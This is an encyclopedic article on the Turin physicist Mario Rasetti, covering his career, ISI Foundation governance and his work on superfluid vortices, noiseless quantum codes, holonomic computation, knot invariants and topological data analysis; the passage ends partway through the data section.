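# Mario Rasetti: theoretical physicist and former president of the ISI Foundation in Turin

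## Who is Mario Rasetti, and what was his part in the ISI Foundation?

Mario Rasetti, born in Turin on 23 July 1941, is an Italian theoretical physicist and professor emeritus at the Politecnico di Torino. He helped found the ISI Foundation (Institute for Scientific Interchange), a private non-profit research institute in Turin, and was its president for years; his presidency ended by 2022. Since 2022 he has chaired the scientific committee of CENTAI, an AI research company also in Turin. Physics Today's *Franco Rasetti* is about a different physicist, who befriended Enrico Fermi as a student at Pisa and later worked with him.

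Most of Rasetti's research concerns the physics of matter and quantum computation, and he came to data late. Italian editors and conference organisers still ask him about AI, and the offices he has held seem to be a good part of the reason. His essay on big data and AI, *Il dato è tratto* (2019), opened an issue of *Asimmetrie*, the magazine of Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics. The biographical note under the essay introduces him as an emeritus professor, the founder and long-time director of the Politecnico's doctoral school, president of ISI and an adviser to the European Commission. It lists his fields last, ending with big data. By 2019 ISI worked mainly on data science, so its president was an obvious person to ask.

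Most public accounts of Rasetti are only a few sentences long, written for a conference programme or a staff page, and they differ on several points. His titles are easier to establish than his dates. The best source for the dates is *Ordinari di fisica in Italia dal dopoguerra al 1980*, a register of Italian physics professors on the University of Pisa's physics server.

### Education, posts and honours

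Rasetti took a degree in nuclear engineering from the Politecnico di Torino in 1967 and another in mathematics, probably from the University of Turin, in 1968. ISI Foundation's *Mario Rasetti*, an undated profile on the institute's website, lists both degrees as coming from the Politecnico. But the register lists "Politecnico di Torino" for the engineering degree and only "Torino" for the mathematics degree, and its compiler states that a city's name alone means its university.

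Rasetti received his doctorate in theoretical physics from Chalmers University of Technology (CTH) in Göteborg, Sweden. ISI's profile gives no year for the doctorate, and the register omits it. The profile then lists Yale, the University of Miami at Coral Gables and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, also without years. The register gives only "several years" of activity in the United States. If the profile is chronological, his American stays fall between 1968 and 1980.

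He returned to Italy for good after winning a national competition for a full professorship. He took up the chair of applied statistical mechanics at the Politecnico on 1 November 1980, first as *professore straordinario*, the probationary grade, and from 1 November 1983 as *ordinario*, a confirmed full professor. He retired on 1 November 2011, aged seventy. The notes contain no dates for his time as director of the doctoral school, though he had presumably stepped down by the time he retired.

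Politecnico di Torino lists Rasetti as scientific head of four funded projects between 2002 and 2010, including one on quantum communication in space and one on superconducting nanodevices. It also lists him as co-author of a paper in *Physics Letters A* in 2022, the year he turned 81. ISI's profile credits him with more than 250 papers and four books.

Rasetti's ISI Foundation profile lists a Majorana Prize for Theoretical Physics (2009), an Outstanding Referee award from the American Institute of Physics (2009) and a Volta Medal for Science (2010). The American Physical Society gives the well-known referee award of that name, so the profile may have the institution wrong. It is unclear from the notes who awarded the Volta Medal.

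Sources disagree about the year Rasetti won the Majorana Prize. ISI's profile gives 2009, while the note under the *Asimmetrie* essay gives 2011, "for field theory". The 2011 date also appears in IUCN Congress' *Prof. Mario Rasetti*, written for a conservation congress in Marseille, and in *Mario Rasetti*, from the business-events company The Innovation Group. These three texts share the same phrases in the same order, down to the closing list of fields, so they are almost certainly copies of a single text, which leaves one source for each year. Birkbeck's *News & Recent Events* records that the *Electronic Journal of Theoretical Physics* gave its Majorana Medal for 2012 to the physicist Basil Hiley. If Rasetti's prize belongs to the same series, it is a journal's annual award, and the journal's own list of winners would settle the year.

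### Statistical mechanics and complex systems

Statistical mechanics, the subject of Rasetti's chair, is the part of physics that derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from the behaviour of its many particles. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, and nobody can follow them one by one. Physicists give up on the individual paths and ask instead how probable each possible arrangement of the whole system is. At temperature $T$, an arrangement with energy $E$ has the probability

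$$p = \frac{e^{-E/kT}}{Z}$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $Z$, the partition function, is the sum of $e^{-E/kT}$ over every possible arrangement. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the cold, arrangements of low energy dominate; in great heat all arrangements become nearly equally likely. Bulk quantities such as pressure or magnetisation are averages over these probabilities, and so most of the labour goes into finding $Z$.

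The Ising model, on which Rasetti published with the Turin physicist Tullio Regge, is the standard example. It treats a magnet as a grid of arrows, each pointing up or down. Two neighbouring arrows contribute an energy of $-J$ if they agree and $+J$ if they do not. Take only two arrows. They have four arrangements, and the chance that they agree is

$$\frac{e^{J/kT}}{e^{J/kT}+e^{-J/kT}}$$

which comes to 88% when $kT = J$ and to 55% when $kT = 10J$. The change with temperature is smooth and unremarkable.

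On a very large square grid, when $kT$ drops below about $2.27J$, most of the arrows across the entire grid line up in one direction, although each arrow interacts only with its four neighbours. Above that temperature the common direction disappears. Checking this by brute force is hopeless, since even a hundred arrows have $2^{100}$ (roughly $10^{30}$) arrangements. Physicists therefore value the few models for which someone has found an exact formula for $Z$.

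Only the grid as a whole has a sharp threshold. Physicists call such a system complex, meaning that it has many interacting parts and that its collective behaviour cannot be deduced from the parts taken singly. If the arrows did not affect one another, the grid's behaviour would be that of one arrow multiplied by the number of arrows.

Epidemics have a threshold too. If each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, an outbreak dies out; if more than one, it can grow. The threshold depends on who meets whom, and a few people with very many contacts can keep a disease circulating that would otherwise fade. Examining a single patient would not reveal this. The ISI Foundation now describes its subject as "complex socio-technical systems", which it studies with statistical physics alongside computer science, network science, AI and computational social science. The physics does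 not carry over automatically, because a population or a market has no agreed equivalent of the known energy $E$ that goes into the formula for a magnet. Researchers therefore have to justify their choice of model case by case.

### Who founded ISI?

ISI gives 1983 as its founding year and names Fondazione CRT, a Turin banking foundation, as its partner and funder. Fondazione CRT says ISI's current work includes predictive models for public health and humanitarian response, with partners such as the World Health Organization. The original idea was broader, and ICT-AGRI-FOOD's older *Istituto per l'Interscambio Scientifico* describes the institute as promoting scientific exchange and offering advanced training across mathematics, physics, computer science and the life sciences.

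The foundation was legally created five years after the date ISI gives for its own founding. *Modifiche allo Statuto della Fondazione I.S.I. Istituto per l'Interscambio scientifico* (2013), a resolution of Piedmont's regional council, traces it to a notary's deed of 24 February 1988, and the regional government recognised it as a legal person that June. The founding members were the Piedmont region, the province of Turin, the city of Turin and the Cassa di Risparmio di Torino, the savings bank from which Fondazione CRT descends. Three of the four founders were public bodies, although the institute calls itself private. The older description adds a second bank, San Paolo, which may have given money without signing the deed.

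Rasetti does not appear in this legal history. The claim that he founded ISI rests on ISI's profile, which states that he "funded" the foundation after winning his chair. This must be a slip for "founded", since the money came from the public bodies and the banks. Fondazione CRT's *Scientist Alessandro Vespignani is the new President of Isi Foundation* instead states that the institute was "established in 1983 under the leadership of Tullio Regge", and does not mention Rasetti. Regge is also on record as ISI's first president.

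Regge was much more famous than Rasetti. *Tullio Regge* (Frè, 2016), a memoir by a physicist who worked closely with him, recounts how Regge made his name in his twenties with Regge poles, a mathematical way to describe how particles scatter off one another. Regge joined the Institute for Advanced Study in 1964 and stayed until 1978, when he returned to his chair at the University of Turin. Rasetti's undated stay in Princeton may have overlapped with his. Frè's dating suggests that the two had written a paper together by about 1981.

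In 1983 both men were in Turin and already collaborating. Regge was in his early fifties and had won the Heineman Prize and the Albert Einstein Award. Rasetti was ten years younger and still on probation as a professor until November. The institute needed money from a regional government and a savings bank, which was a good reason to put Regge at its head. Rasetti could still have done much of the work of setting it up. If he did, both accounts are true, since Regge led the new institute, Rasetti helped build it, and the four bodies legally founded it in 1988.

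Frè's portrait of Regge gives this some support. He describes a man who had no wish to create a school and lost interest in his own ideas once others had turned them into an organised field of research. Someone like that would have needed a partner willing to run things. Frè mentions Regge's term in the European Parliament but never mentions ISI. However, the memoir is short and mostly about physics, so the omission should not count for much. Papers from 1983 naming the organisers would settle the matter, as might the 1988 deed if it names the first board. Until someone produces them, the evidence supports calling Rasetti a co-founder at most.

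### The presidency

The earliest firm evidence of Rasetti as president is a list of ISI's board from September 2013, but he may have taken office some years before. The list also includes Valentino Castellani, a former mayor of Turin. Regione Piemonte's *Fondazione I.S.I* (2009) records that the regional council elected Castellani to the board in June 2009, with 20 of 36 votes. Under the 2013 statute, the board served for five years. If the same was true earlier, the board on the 2013 list could be the one that took office around 2009, possibly with Rasetti already as president. This is a guess based on one board member's dates.

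The end of Rasetti's presidency is easier to date. The ISI Foundation's *Prof. Alessandro Vespignani has been appointed as the new President* (2022) is dated 6 October. Vespignani is a physicist at Northeastern University in the United States who models epidemics. Rasetti was still president in October 2019, according to the *Asimmetrie* note, and the IUCN Congress listed him as president for a session on 4 September 2021. The second date is less reliable because the congress used his stock biography, which may have been out of date. He probably stepped down in late 2021 or in 2022.

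Rasetti is no longer president of the ISI Foundation, although his profile on ISI's website still gives him that title and a magazine used it as late as November 2025. ISI Foundation's *Alessandro Vespignani insignito del Premio EPS* (2025), a press release from that same month, names Vespignani as president, and the board listed on ISI's website consists of Vespignani, Pierluigi Poggiolini and Annapaola Venezia. The profile may simply not have been updated, since the latest year it mentions is 2010. Another possibility is that someone shortened a longer title. The 2013 statute allowed the board to name an honorary president for life from among the leading figures in the institute's scientific work, and a later statute replaced that post with a "Presidente Emerito". ISI may have given Rasetti one of these titles, but his profile has only "President".

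As president, Rasetti had considerable power. Under the 2013 rules that Regione Piemonte approved, each of the four founders named one board member, and those four chose a president from the scientific community with at least three votes. The president served a renewable five-year term. He chaired the board, where he had the casting vote, and the scientific committee, whose members the board appointed on his proposal. Rasetti therefore prepared the projects, chaired the committee that judged them, and chaired the board, which had to follow the committee's opinion on research. He was largely responsible for ISI's scientific direction, at least in those years, and this is better documented than the claim about its founding.

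That arrangement lasted until June 2016. Regione Piemonte's *Approvazione del nuovo statuto della Fondazione I.S.I* (2016) sets out the changes, which ISI's board had adopted that May. The board shrank from five members to three, with the option of adding two more. The region and the other public founders gave up their right to appoint anyone. The board still had to consult the scientific committee but no longer had to follow its opinion, and it took over research strategy. The regional council reasoned that private parties could run the institute effectively and would bring the money to develop it. Since Rasetti was president in 2013 and again, or still, in 2019, he very probably presided over this change as well.

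In practice, this left Fondazione CRT as the only one of the four founders with a say in appointments. Fondazione CRT and a sister body, Fondazione Sviluppo e Crescita-CRT, appointed Vespignani when he took over in 2022. ISI's board adopted yet another statute in October 2025, which tied ISI more closely to Fondazione CRT. Regione Piemonte's *Fondazione Istituto per l'Interscambio Scientifico* (2026), the decree that registered the statute, gives the reform's purpose as making ISI's aims plainly "instrumental" to those of Fondazione CRT.

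## What did Rasetti contribute to mathematical physics?

Rasetti's physics is easier to check than the record of the positions he held, because other physicists have restated and used his formulas. Three groups of papers stand out, all written with co-authors. In 1975 he and Tullio Regge worked out a theory of vortices in quantum fluids, years before the two worked together at ISI. In 1997 he and Paolo Zanardi, then at ISI, found a way to shield quantum information from noise. A longer series, with Zanardi and later with Annalisa Marzuoli of the University of Pavia, deals with quantum computing by means of geometry and topology.

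### Vortices in superfluid helium

Below about 2.2 kelvin, liquid helium becomes a superfluid and flows without friction. Quantum mechanics restricts the ways in which it can rotate. A single wave describes the whole fluid, and the fluid moves fastest where the phase of the wave (its position in the cycle of crest and trough) changes most quickly from place to place. Round any closed loop the phase has to return to its starting point, so it can change only by a whole number of cycles. The circulation, which is the velocity $\mathbf{u}$ added up round the loop, therefore comes in fixed steps:

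$$\oint \mathbf{u}\cdot d\mathbf{x} = n\,\frac{h}{m}$$

Here $h$ is Planck's constant, $m$ is the mass of a helium atom and $n$ is a whole number. Physicists call this the Feynman–Onsager relation. Because of it, superfluid helium in a spinning bucket cannot rotate as one body. Instead, thin vortex lines form, with cores about as wide as an atom, and the fluid circles around each one. These lines cannot end in the middle of the fluid, so each one either ends at a wall or closes into a ring.

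Rasetti and Regge treated a vortex line as a curve $\mathbf{R}(\sigma,t)$ moving through space, where $\sigma$ labels the points along the curve and $t$ is time. The curve is all one has to follow. Its shape determines the velocity of the surrounding fluid by the same law that gives the magnetic field around a wire. What they needed was a Lagrangian, an expression from which the equations of motion follow once one requires that its total over time stay the same under any slight change in the motion. Holm and Stechmann (2004), in *Hasimoto Transformation and Vortex Soliton Motion Driven by Fluid Helicity*, restate the Rasetti–Regge Lagrangian as

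$$L = \frac13\int \mathbf{R}\cdot\left(\frac{\partial\mathbf{R}}{\partial\sigma}\times\frac{\partial\mathbf{R}}{\partial t}\right)d\sigma \;-\; H$$

in units that set the density and the circulation to one. Here $\partial\mathbf{R}/\partial t$, or $\dot{\mathbf{R}}$ for short, is the velocity of the line, $\partial\mathbf{R}/\partial\sigma$, or $\mathbf{R}_\sigma$, points along the curve, and $H$ is the energy of the flow, which depends on the curve's shape. In most of mechanics the first term would be a kinetic energy, with a mass and the square of a velocity. This one has no mass in it, and the velocity enters only once. Its meaning is geometric. Over time it adds up the volume between the origin and the surface that the moving line sweeps out, and the factor of one third is the one in the formula for the volume of a pyramid.

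The equation of motion that follows is

$$\dot{\mathbf{R}}_\perp = -\frac{1}{|\mathbf{R}_\sigma|^2}\,\mathbf{R}_\sigma\times\frac{\delta H}{\delta \mathbf{R}}$$

where $\delta H/\delta\mathbf{R}$ measures how the energy changes when one shifts the curve slightly at a given point. The line moves at right angles both to itself and to the direction in which its energy rises. A vortex ring, the superfluid's version of a smoke ring, is the simplest case. A wider ring has more energy, so the energy rises outwards in the plane of the ring, and the ring travels forward along its axis without shrinking. The equation fixes only the part of the velocity perpendicular to the line ($\dot{\mathbf{R}}_\perp$), since sliding a curve along itself leaves the same curve.

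The usual method of turning a classical theory into a quantum one starts from positions and momenta that are independent of each other. But here the momentum is $\tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{R}\times\mathbf{R}_\sigma$, so the shape of the line determines it. Rasetti and Regge used Paul Dirac's procedure for such cases to obtain a new Poisson bracket, a rule for calculating from the energy how any quantity changes in time. Jerrold Marsden and Alan Weinstein derived a bracket for vortex lines in a different way in 1983, and Holm and Stechmann prove that the two brackets agree after allowing for the different ways of labelling points on the curve.

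The bracket also gives what physicists call an algebra of currents. Take any smooth vector field $\mathbf{a}$ and add up its component along the vortex line, $J_{\mathbf{a}}=\oint \mathbf{a}\cdot d\mathbf{R}$. Two such currents combine into a third:

$$\{J_{\mathbf{a}},J_{\mathbf{b}}\} = J_{\,\mathrm{curl}\,\mathbf{a}\,\times\,\mathrm{curl}\,\mathbf{b}}$$

A quantum theory of vortices would replace the currents with operators that obey the same relation. In *A geometric approach to quantum vortices*, Penna and Spera (1989) interpreted the algebra in terms of volume-preserving deformations of space and traced the Feynman–Onsager relation to the same geometry.

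A closed vortex line can form a knot, and two closed lines can hook together like links in a chain. In an ideal fluid the lines move with the flow and never cross, so the flow cannot untie a knot, however much it stretches it. Topology studies properties that survive stretching and bending, such as knottedness or the number of holes in a surface. For vortices the basic topological quantity is the helicity, $\int \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathrm{curl}\,\mathbf{u}\;d^3x$, which measures how often the lines link. It stays constant for any energy $H$ that depends only on the vorticity. In real helium, vortex lines that meet can break and rejoin, and Sriramkumar points out in *Superfluid helicity and vortex reconnections* that these reconnections change the linking.

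Later physicists applied both the Lagrangian and the bracket to systems other than helium. *Geometry of quantum hydrodynamics in theoretical chemistry* (2020) credits Rasetti and Regge with the first Hamiltonian formulation of vortex-line dynamics, meaning one that derives the motion from the energy through a bracket. *Holonomy and vortex structures in quantum hydrodynamics* (2020) adds their Lagrangian to the one for the Schrödinger equation, so that a vortex line and a quantum particle act on each other. *Ideal interaction dynamics of defects and background fields in condensed matter* (2026) applies the bracket, apparently for the first time, to nematic liquid crystals, whose rod-shaped molecules line up.

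Speliotopoulos (2002) gives the most ambitious reading, in *A Topological String*. The first term of the Lagrangian contains no measure of distance on the surface that the line sweeps out, so by itself it defines a topological field theory, whose results depend only on topology. He expected vortex lines to become the first real-world application of such theories. But he wrote that the quantum theory of vortex lines had advanced much more slowly than the experiments, and *Holonomy and vortex structures in quantum hydrodynamics* cites a proof that infinitely thin lines of this type cannot be quantized in three dimensions. Although Rasetti and Regge wanted a quantum theory, their classical mechanics has lasted best.

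### Protecting quantum information

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the unit of quantum information, can be in a combination $\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle$, where $|\alpha|^2$ and $|\beta|^2$ are the probabilities of reading 0 and 1. Quantum computers also depend on the phase between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If a stray field shifts the phase of $|1\rangle$ by an unknown angle, averaging over all the possible angles removes the phase relation, and the qubit becomes equivalent to an ordinary bit that is 0 or 1 with those same probabilities. This loss of quantum information through contact with the surroundings is called decoherence. The phase relation typically decays as $e^{-t/\tau}$, and without some remedy the time $\tau$ limits how long a reliable computation can last. Cooling does not eliminate decoherence, which occurs even at absolute zero.

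The established remedy for noise in the 1990s was error correction, which spreads the information over several qubits, checks them for damage and repairs it. Its theorists assumed that each qubit had an independent source of noise. In *Noiseless Quantum Codes* (1997), Zanardi and Rasetti considered the opposite case, in which the same noise acts on every qubit, and asked whether some states would be completely unaffected.

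Two qubits are enough to see how. Let the noise shift the phase of every $|1\rangle$ by the same angle $\varphi$. The states $|01\rangle$ and $|10\rangle$ each contain a single 1, so both pick up the factor $e^{i\varphi}$, and the combination

$$\frac{|01\rangle-|10\rangle}{\sqrt2}$$

changes only by an overall factor, which no measurement can detect. Noise that flips both qubits does no harm either, as it merely reverses the sign. Physicists treat a qubit as a spin of one half, and this combination, the singlet, is the state in which two spins cancel to a total of zero. If the noise acts on all qubits alike, it can act only through the total spin, and there is then nothing for it to act on.

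A single state stores no information, however, just as a coin with two heads cannot record a choice. At least two protected states are necessary, and for these one needs four qubits. Four spins of one half have $2^4=16$ independent states, which fall into groups according to their total spin. Spin 2 occurs once and has five states; spin 1 occurs three times with three states each; spin 0 occurs twice with one state each. That makes $5+9+2=16$. Zanardi and Rasetti write the two spin-zero states as

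$$|\psi_1\rangle=\tfrac12\big(|1001\rangle-|0101\rangle+|0110\rangle-|1010\rangle\big)$$

$$|\psi_2\rangle=\tfrac12\big(|1001\rangle-|0011\rangle+|0110\rangle-|1100\rangle\big)$$

Up to a sign, $|\psi_1\rangle$ consists of one singlet on qubits 1 and 2 and another on qubits 3 and 4, while $|\psi_2\rangle$ pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The two states overlap by one half, so they cannot serve directly as the 0 and 1 of a new qubit. The orthogonal states $|\psi_1\rangle$ for 0 and $(2|\psi_2\rangle-|\psi_1\rangle)/\sqrt3$ for 1 can be used instead. Any combination of these two is immune to the noise, whatever its strength and the initial state of the surroundings.

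The overhead falls as the system grows. For an even number $N$ of qubits, the number of spin-zero states is

$$n(N)=\frac{N!}{(N/2)!\,(N/2+1)!}$$

which gives 1, 2 and 5 for two, four and six qubits. A hundred qubits would hold roughly ninety protected ones.

All this depends on the noise being the same everywhere. Zanardi and Rasetti justify this assumption for qubits that are much closer together than the distance over which the noise varies. For small violations, they only say they expect a low error rate. A short calculation supports this for two qubits. If their phase shifts differ by an angle $\delta$, the singlet turns into another state with probability $\sin^2(\delta/2)$, or 0.25% for a mismatch of a tenth of a radian. But such errors accumulate, and the singlet is no longer protected when the noise on each qubit is independent.

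Experimenters have confirmed the principle on a small scale. In 2001 David Kielpinski and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology stored a qubit in a pair of beryllium ions, where it lasted up to ten times longer than in a single ion. Two ions were enough because the noise affected only phases. In 2004 Mohamed Bourennane and colleagues encoded a qubit in four photons, as in the example above, and verified that it withstood collective noise. Both experiments protected only one qubit, far fewer than a quantum computer would need.

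Zanardi and Rasetti acknowledge that others had already found the simplest version, for noise that disturbs only phases. They added protection against noise that also exchanges energy with the qubits, and a general construction for systems of more than two levels. *Theory of Quantum Error Correction for General Noise* soon extended the idea to noiseless subsystems, in which noise may scramble part of a state as long as it doesn't affect the part that holds the information. Three qubits are then enough. The same framework also covers conventional error-correcting codes, so the two approaches are more closely related than they appeared in 1997.

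### Gates from closed loops

A computer also has to change the information it stores. In *Holonomic Quantum Computation* (1999), Zanardi and Rasetti proposed using geometry to do this. A similar effect occurs on a globe. Suppose someone carries an arrow, lying flat on the surface, from the north pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back up to the pole, without ever twisting the arrow. It comes back turned by 90 degrees. The angle depends on the area inside the route, not on the speed of the trip. Mathematicians call this turn a holonomy.

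In a quantum system, the settings of the control fields play the part of the position on the globe. An experimenter changes them slowly and brings them back to where they began. If the system has a single state at the energy in question, it returns with just an extra phase. If it has $n$ states of exactly the same energy, the loop can mix them, and the result is an $n\times n$ matrix:

$$\Gamma(\gamma)=\mathbf{P}\exp\oint_\gamma A,\qquad (A_\mu)^{\alpha\beta}=\langle\psi^\alpha(\lambda)|\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda^\mu}|\psi^\beta(\lambda)\rangle$$

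Here $\gamma$ is the loop, $\lambda$ stands for the control settings, and $A$ describes how the $n$ states turn into one another as the settings change. The symbol $\mathbf{P}$ means that the contributions are multiplied in their order along the loop, because the product of matrices generally depends on their order. The matrix $\Gamma$ is the gate, and small timing errors do not affect it as long as the changes remain slow.

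Following one loop and then another multiplies their matrices, and following a loop backwards undoes its gate. Zanardi and Rasetti use this to prove that almost any two loops are enough to approximate every possible operation on the $n$ states to any desired accuracy. They note that the proof does not show how to find the sequence of loops, and that in their basic model the number of elementary loops grows exponentially with the number of qubits. To avoid this growth, they suggest a system built from parts that the experimenter can control in pairs, but they leave the choice of physical system open.

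Their worked example is a single mode of light with energy $\hbar\omega\,n(n-1)$, where $n$ is now the number of photons. The energy is zero with either no photons or one, so these two states can serve as a qubit, and the controls are standard operations on laser light. Rasetti was still publishing on quantum optics in 2022.

The need for slow changes has been the main practical obstacle. *Exact solutions of the isoholonomic problem and the optimal control problem*, which credits Zanardi and Rasetti with the first proposal of this kind, explains that the loop has to be slow enough for the geometry to work but must finish before decoherence sets in. One answer is to find the shortest loop that gives the desired gate. Another is to drop the slow changes, as *Nonadiabatic Holonomic Quantum Computation and Its Optimal Control* (2023) does. Physicists at ETH Zurich made fast gates of this type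 in a superconducting circuit in 2013. Zanardi, with Lian-Ao Wu and Daniel Lidar, combined holonomic gates and noiseless codes in a single scheme.

### Spin networks and knots

The four-qubit code contains the germ of Rasetti's next model. Its two basic states differ only in which spins form pairs, and Marzuoli and Rasetti, in *Spin network quantum simulator* (2002), made such regroupings the basis of a general computer. Consider three spins. One can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. The total is the same, but the intermediate spin is a different quantity in each case. The formula that converts one description into the other is

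$$|(a(bc)_e)_f\rangle=\sum_d(-1)^{a+b+c+f}\sqrt{(2d+1)(2e+1)}\begin{Bmatrix}a&b&d\\c&f&e\end{Bmatrix}|((ab)_d\,c)_f\rangle$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three spins, $f$ is their total, and $d$ and $e$ are the intermediate values. The array in braces is a 6j symbol, a number that physicists have long used in atomic and nuclear theory. For three spins of one half with a total of one half, the formula implies that if the first two certainly cancel, a measurement would find the last two cancelling one time in four.

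In *Computing Spin Networks*, Marzuoli and Rasetti represent a model of quantum computation as a graph. Each point is a way of bracketing the spins, and each line is an elementary move between two points, either a regrouping or a swap of two neighbours. Each regrouping is a gate, and a computation is a path through the graph. Rotations of the total spin provide another set of gates. The ordinary quantum computer is the special case in which all the spins are one half.

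The model was unusually well suited to a problem about knots. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities calculated from a drawing of a knot that are the same for every drawing of that knot. The best known is the Jones polynomial. It equals 1 for a plain loop and $t+t^3-t^4$ for one of the two mirror-image trefoils, the simplest true knots, so pulling can't turn that trefoil into a plain loop. Calculating the polynomial for large knots is very hard. At most of the values of $t$ that matter in physics, exact evaluation belongs to a class of counting problems that computer scientists regard as intractable.

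In *Quantum automata, braid group and link polynomials* (2006), Garnerone, Marzuoli and Rasetti use the fact that every knot is a braid with its ends joined. They assign a spin to each strand and a gate to each crossing. Their model uses a modified algebra of spins that distinguishes crossing over from crossing under, because swapping two ordinary spins twice restores the original state, while two strands that have crossed twice may be wound round each other. The computer runs through the braid one crossing at a time, and the amplitude for ending in a chosen final state (the number whose squared size is the probability) gives the value of the link polynomial. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of crossings.

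In *Quantum knitting* (2006), Garnerone, Marzuoli and Rasetti credit Dorit Aharonov, Vaughan Jones and Zeph Landau with the efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the Jones polynomial. The method Rasetti developed with Garnerone and Marzuoli covers a larger family, the coloured Jones polynomials, in which the strands may have spins other than one half. Garnerone and colleagues at first left open whether a quantum computer could carry out each step efficiently. In *Efficient quantum processing of 3–manifold topological invariants* (2007), Garnerone, Marzuoli and Rasetti describe the algorithm for coloured polynomials as already proved efficient in their earlier papers, and extend it to invariants of three-dimensional spaces. The results matter for computer science as well as topology, because any problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently can be recast as approximating a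 Jones polynomial.

Marzuoli and Rasetti say such schemes are attractive because topological and geometrical quantities are often stable against local disturbances. In most of his physics, Rasetti similarly looks for a symmetry or a topological property that a disturbance cannot alter, and uses it to store the information. This works only against disturbances that preserve that property, which is why reconnecting vortices and uneven noise cause problems. He later applied the topological part of this approach to data.

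## How did he move from physics to data science and AI?

Rasetti came to data science some years after the institute he presided over. In 2003 ISI began to coordinate a large research programme on complex systems, which gradually shifted towards networks and data. He began publishing his own papers on data in about 2013. In 2022, at eighty, he took up his post at CENTAI.

### The Lagrange Project

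Fondazione CRT conceived and funds the programme, called the Lagrange Project, while ISI coordinates the science. The project funds young researchers and tries to bring universities and businesses in Piedmont and the Valle d'Aosta closer together. Fondazione CRT's *Lagrange Project* reports more than €44 million in spending and more than 800 researchers since 2003. An older directory entry, Complexity Explorer's *Lagrange Project*, gives €40 million and nearly 700. Both sets of figures work out to at least €55,000 per researcher, although some of the money presumably went into the project's annual prize.

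The prize's winners roughly show how the field changed. The first, in 2008, were the mathematician Yakov Sinai and the economist Brian Arthur, and the physicist Giorgio Parisi won in 2009. A run of network researchers followed, including Albert-László Barabási, Lada Adamic, Duncan Watts and Mark Newman. Tina Eliassi-Rad won in 2023 for data mining and machine learning, and Iyad Rahwan in 2025 for work on how people and machines interact. The fellowships have also shifted toward data science and AI, and each year ten researchers now get twelve months to apply them to problems such as public health and the future of cities.

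Complexity was still the main theme in 2007. Fondazione Giannino Bassetti's *Understanding Complexity* (2007) announced a two-day conference in Turin that November, supported by ISI, on complexity in natural, social and technological systems. Moving from complexity to data is a short step, because mobile phones and the web began to supply large amounts of the human contact data needed to model epidemics.

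It is hard to say how much of this was Rasetti's doing. Fondazione CRT credits no individual with the project, which began in 2003, and the first firm date for his presidency is 2013. By then his powers as president gave him a large say in ISI's research, but it is unclear whether he helped to design the project.

### Why a physicist turned to data

Rasetti's main partner in this work was Emanuela Merelli of the University of Camerino. In *Non locality, Topology, Formal Languages* (2013), they sketched a proposal to sort data sets by their topology and describe them with formal languages. They set out the full programme in *The Topological Field Theory of Data* (2015), with money from a European Commission research grant.

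Rasetti and Merelli begin by asking whether a theory could do for complex systems what statistical mechanics did for heat. Statistical mechanics works because the particles it describes are identical and practically infinite in number, known equations govern their motion, and anyone can repeat the experiments. It also assumes that a system left to itself visits all its accessible states equally. Human society meets none of these conditions. People differ from one another and follow their own strategies, and nobody can rerun a pandemic. Researchers have only the records, so Rasetti and Merelli treat the data itself as the thing to explain.

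They also argue, less carefully, from the quantity of data. They estimate that 4 zettabytes of information were created and exchanged in 2013, say this amount grows by 40% a year, and expect it to reach a yottabyte (1,000 zettabytes) in four years. At that rate, it would reach only about 15 zettabytes in four years and would take more than sixteen years to reach a yottabyte. The case for a new method does not depend on this figure.

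A longer version, *Topological Field Theory of Data*, appeared in 2016 as a book chapter. In it, Rasetti and Merelli reject *Wired* magazine's 2008 claim that science could do without theories if it had enough data and computing power. They wanted a theory of data and looked for it in topology.

### Persistent homology

They start from persistent homology, an existing method they credit to Gunnar Carlsson, Herbert Edelsbrunner and others. It detects holes in a data set and records how long each lasts as the scale of observation grows.

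Suppose four points sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and any two are joined if they are at most $\eta$ apart. When $\eta$ is below 1, the four points are separate. At $\eta=1$ the four sides appear and enclose a hole. The diagonals appear when $\eta$ reaches their length, $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Under the usual rule, named after Leopold Vietoris and Eliyahu Rips, any three points within $\eta$ of one another also get a filled triangle, and any four get a solid tetrahedron. These close the hole at $\sqrt2$, so it persists from 1 to about 1.41, a lifetime of about 0.41.

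A computer cannot see the hole, so it needs a calculation. Number the corners $v_1$ to $v_4$ and let the boundary $\partial$ of an edge be its end minus its start. Going once round the square, everything cancels:

$$\partial\big([v_1v_2]+[v_2v_3]+[v_3v_4]+[v_4v_1]\big)=(v_2-v_1)+(v_3-v_2)+(v_4-v_3)+(v_1-v_4)=0$$

A chain of edges without a boundary is a cycle. It surrounds a hole unless it is itself the boundary of something solid. The loop surrounds a hole at $\eta=1$, where there are no triangles, but not at $\eta=\sqrt2$, where it is the boundary of two triangles that share a diagonal. The Betti number $b_1$ is the number of independent cycles that surround holes, while $b_0$ counts separate pieces and $b_2$ counts enclosed cavities. *Semantic Communication meets System 2 ML* (2025) explains the appeal of such counts by contrasting them with Claude Shannon's measure of information, a single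 number that leaves out how the parts of the data relate.

Analysts usually treat long-lived holes as signal and short-lived ones as noise. Four points give little evidence for telling them apart. Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 give more, because their loop appears at about 0.52 and lasts until 1.73.

Rasetti and Merelli like topology because it does not depend on coordinates, which are often arbitrary outside physics. If one axis is income and the other is age, no law fixes how many euros equal a year. But the calculation above still uses distances. If a change of units stretches the square into a rectangle with sides 1 and 2, the loop lasts only from 2 to 2.24. Rasetti and Merelli recognise this problem and propose a different way of growing the complex, based on Morse theory, that they describe as purely topological.

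### From a shape to a field theory

A simplicial complex is a filled-in figure made of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues. Rasetti and Merelli want to define a field on it, whereas most analysts would only compute its Betti numbers.

In physics, a field assigns something to each point of space, as a weather map assigns a temperature to each town. Their template is Yang–Mills theory, a kind of field theory that physicists use to describe the forces between elementary particles. In such a theory, physicists can change the local system of description from point to point without changing the physics, and all the permitted changes form the gauge group. On a data set, every point would carry a copy of what the gauge group acts on, and the field would pick one element from each copy.

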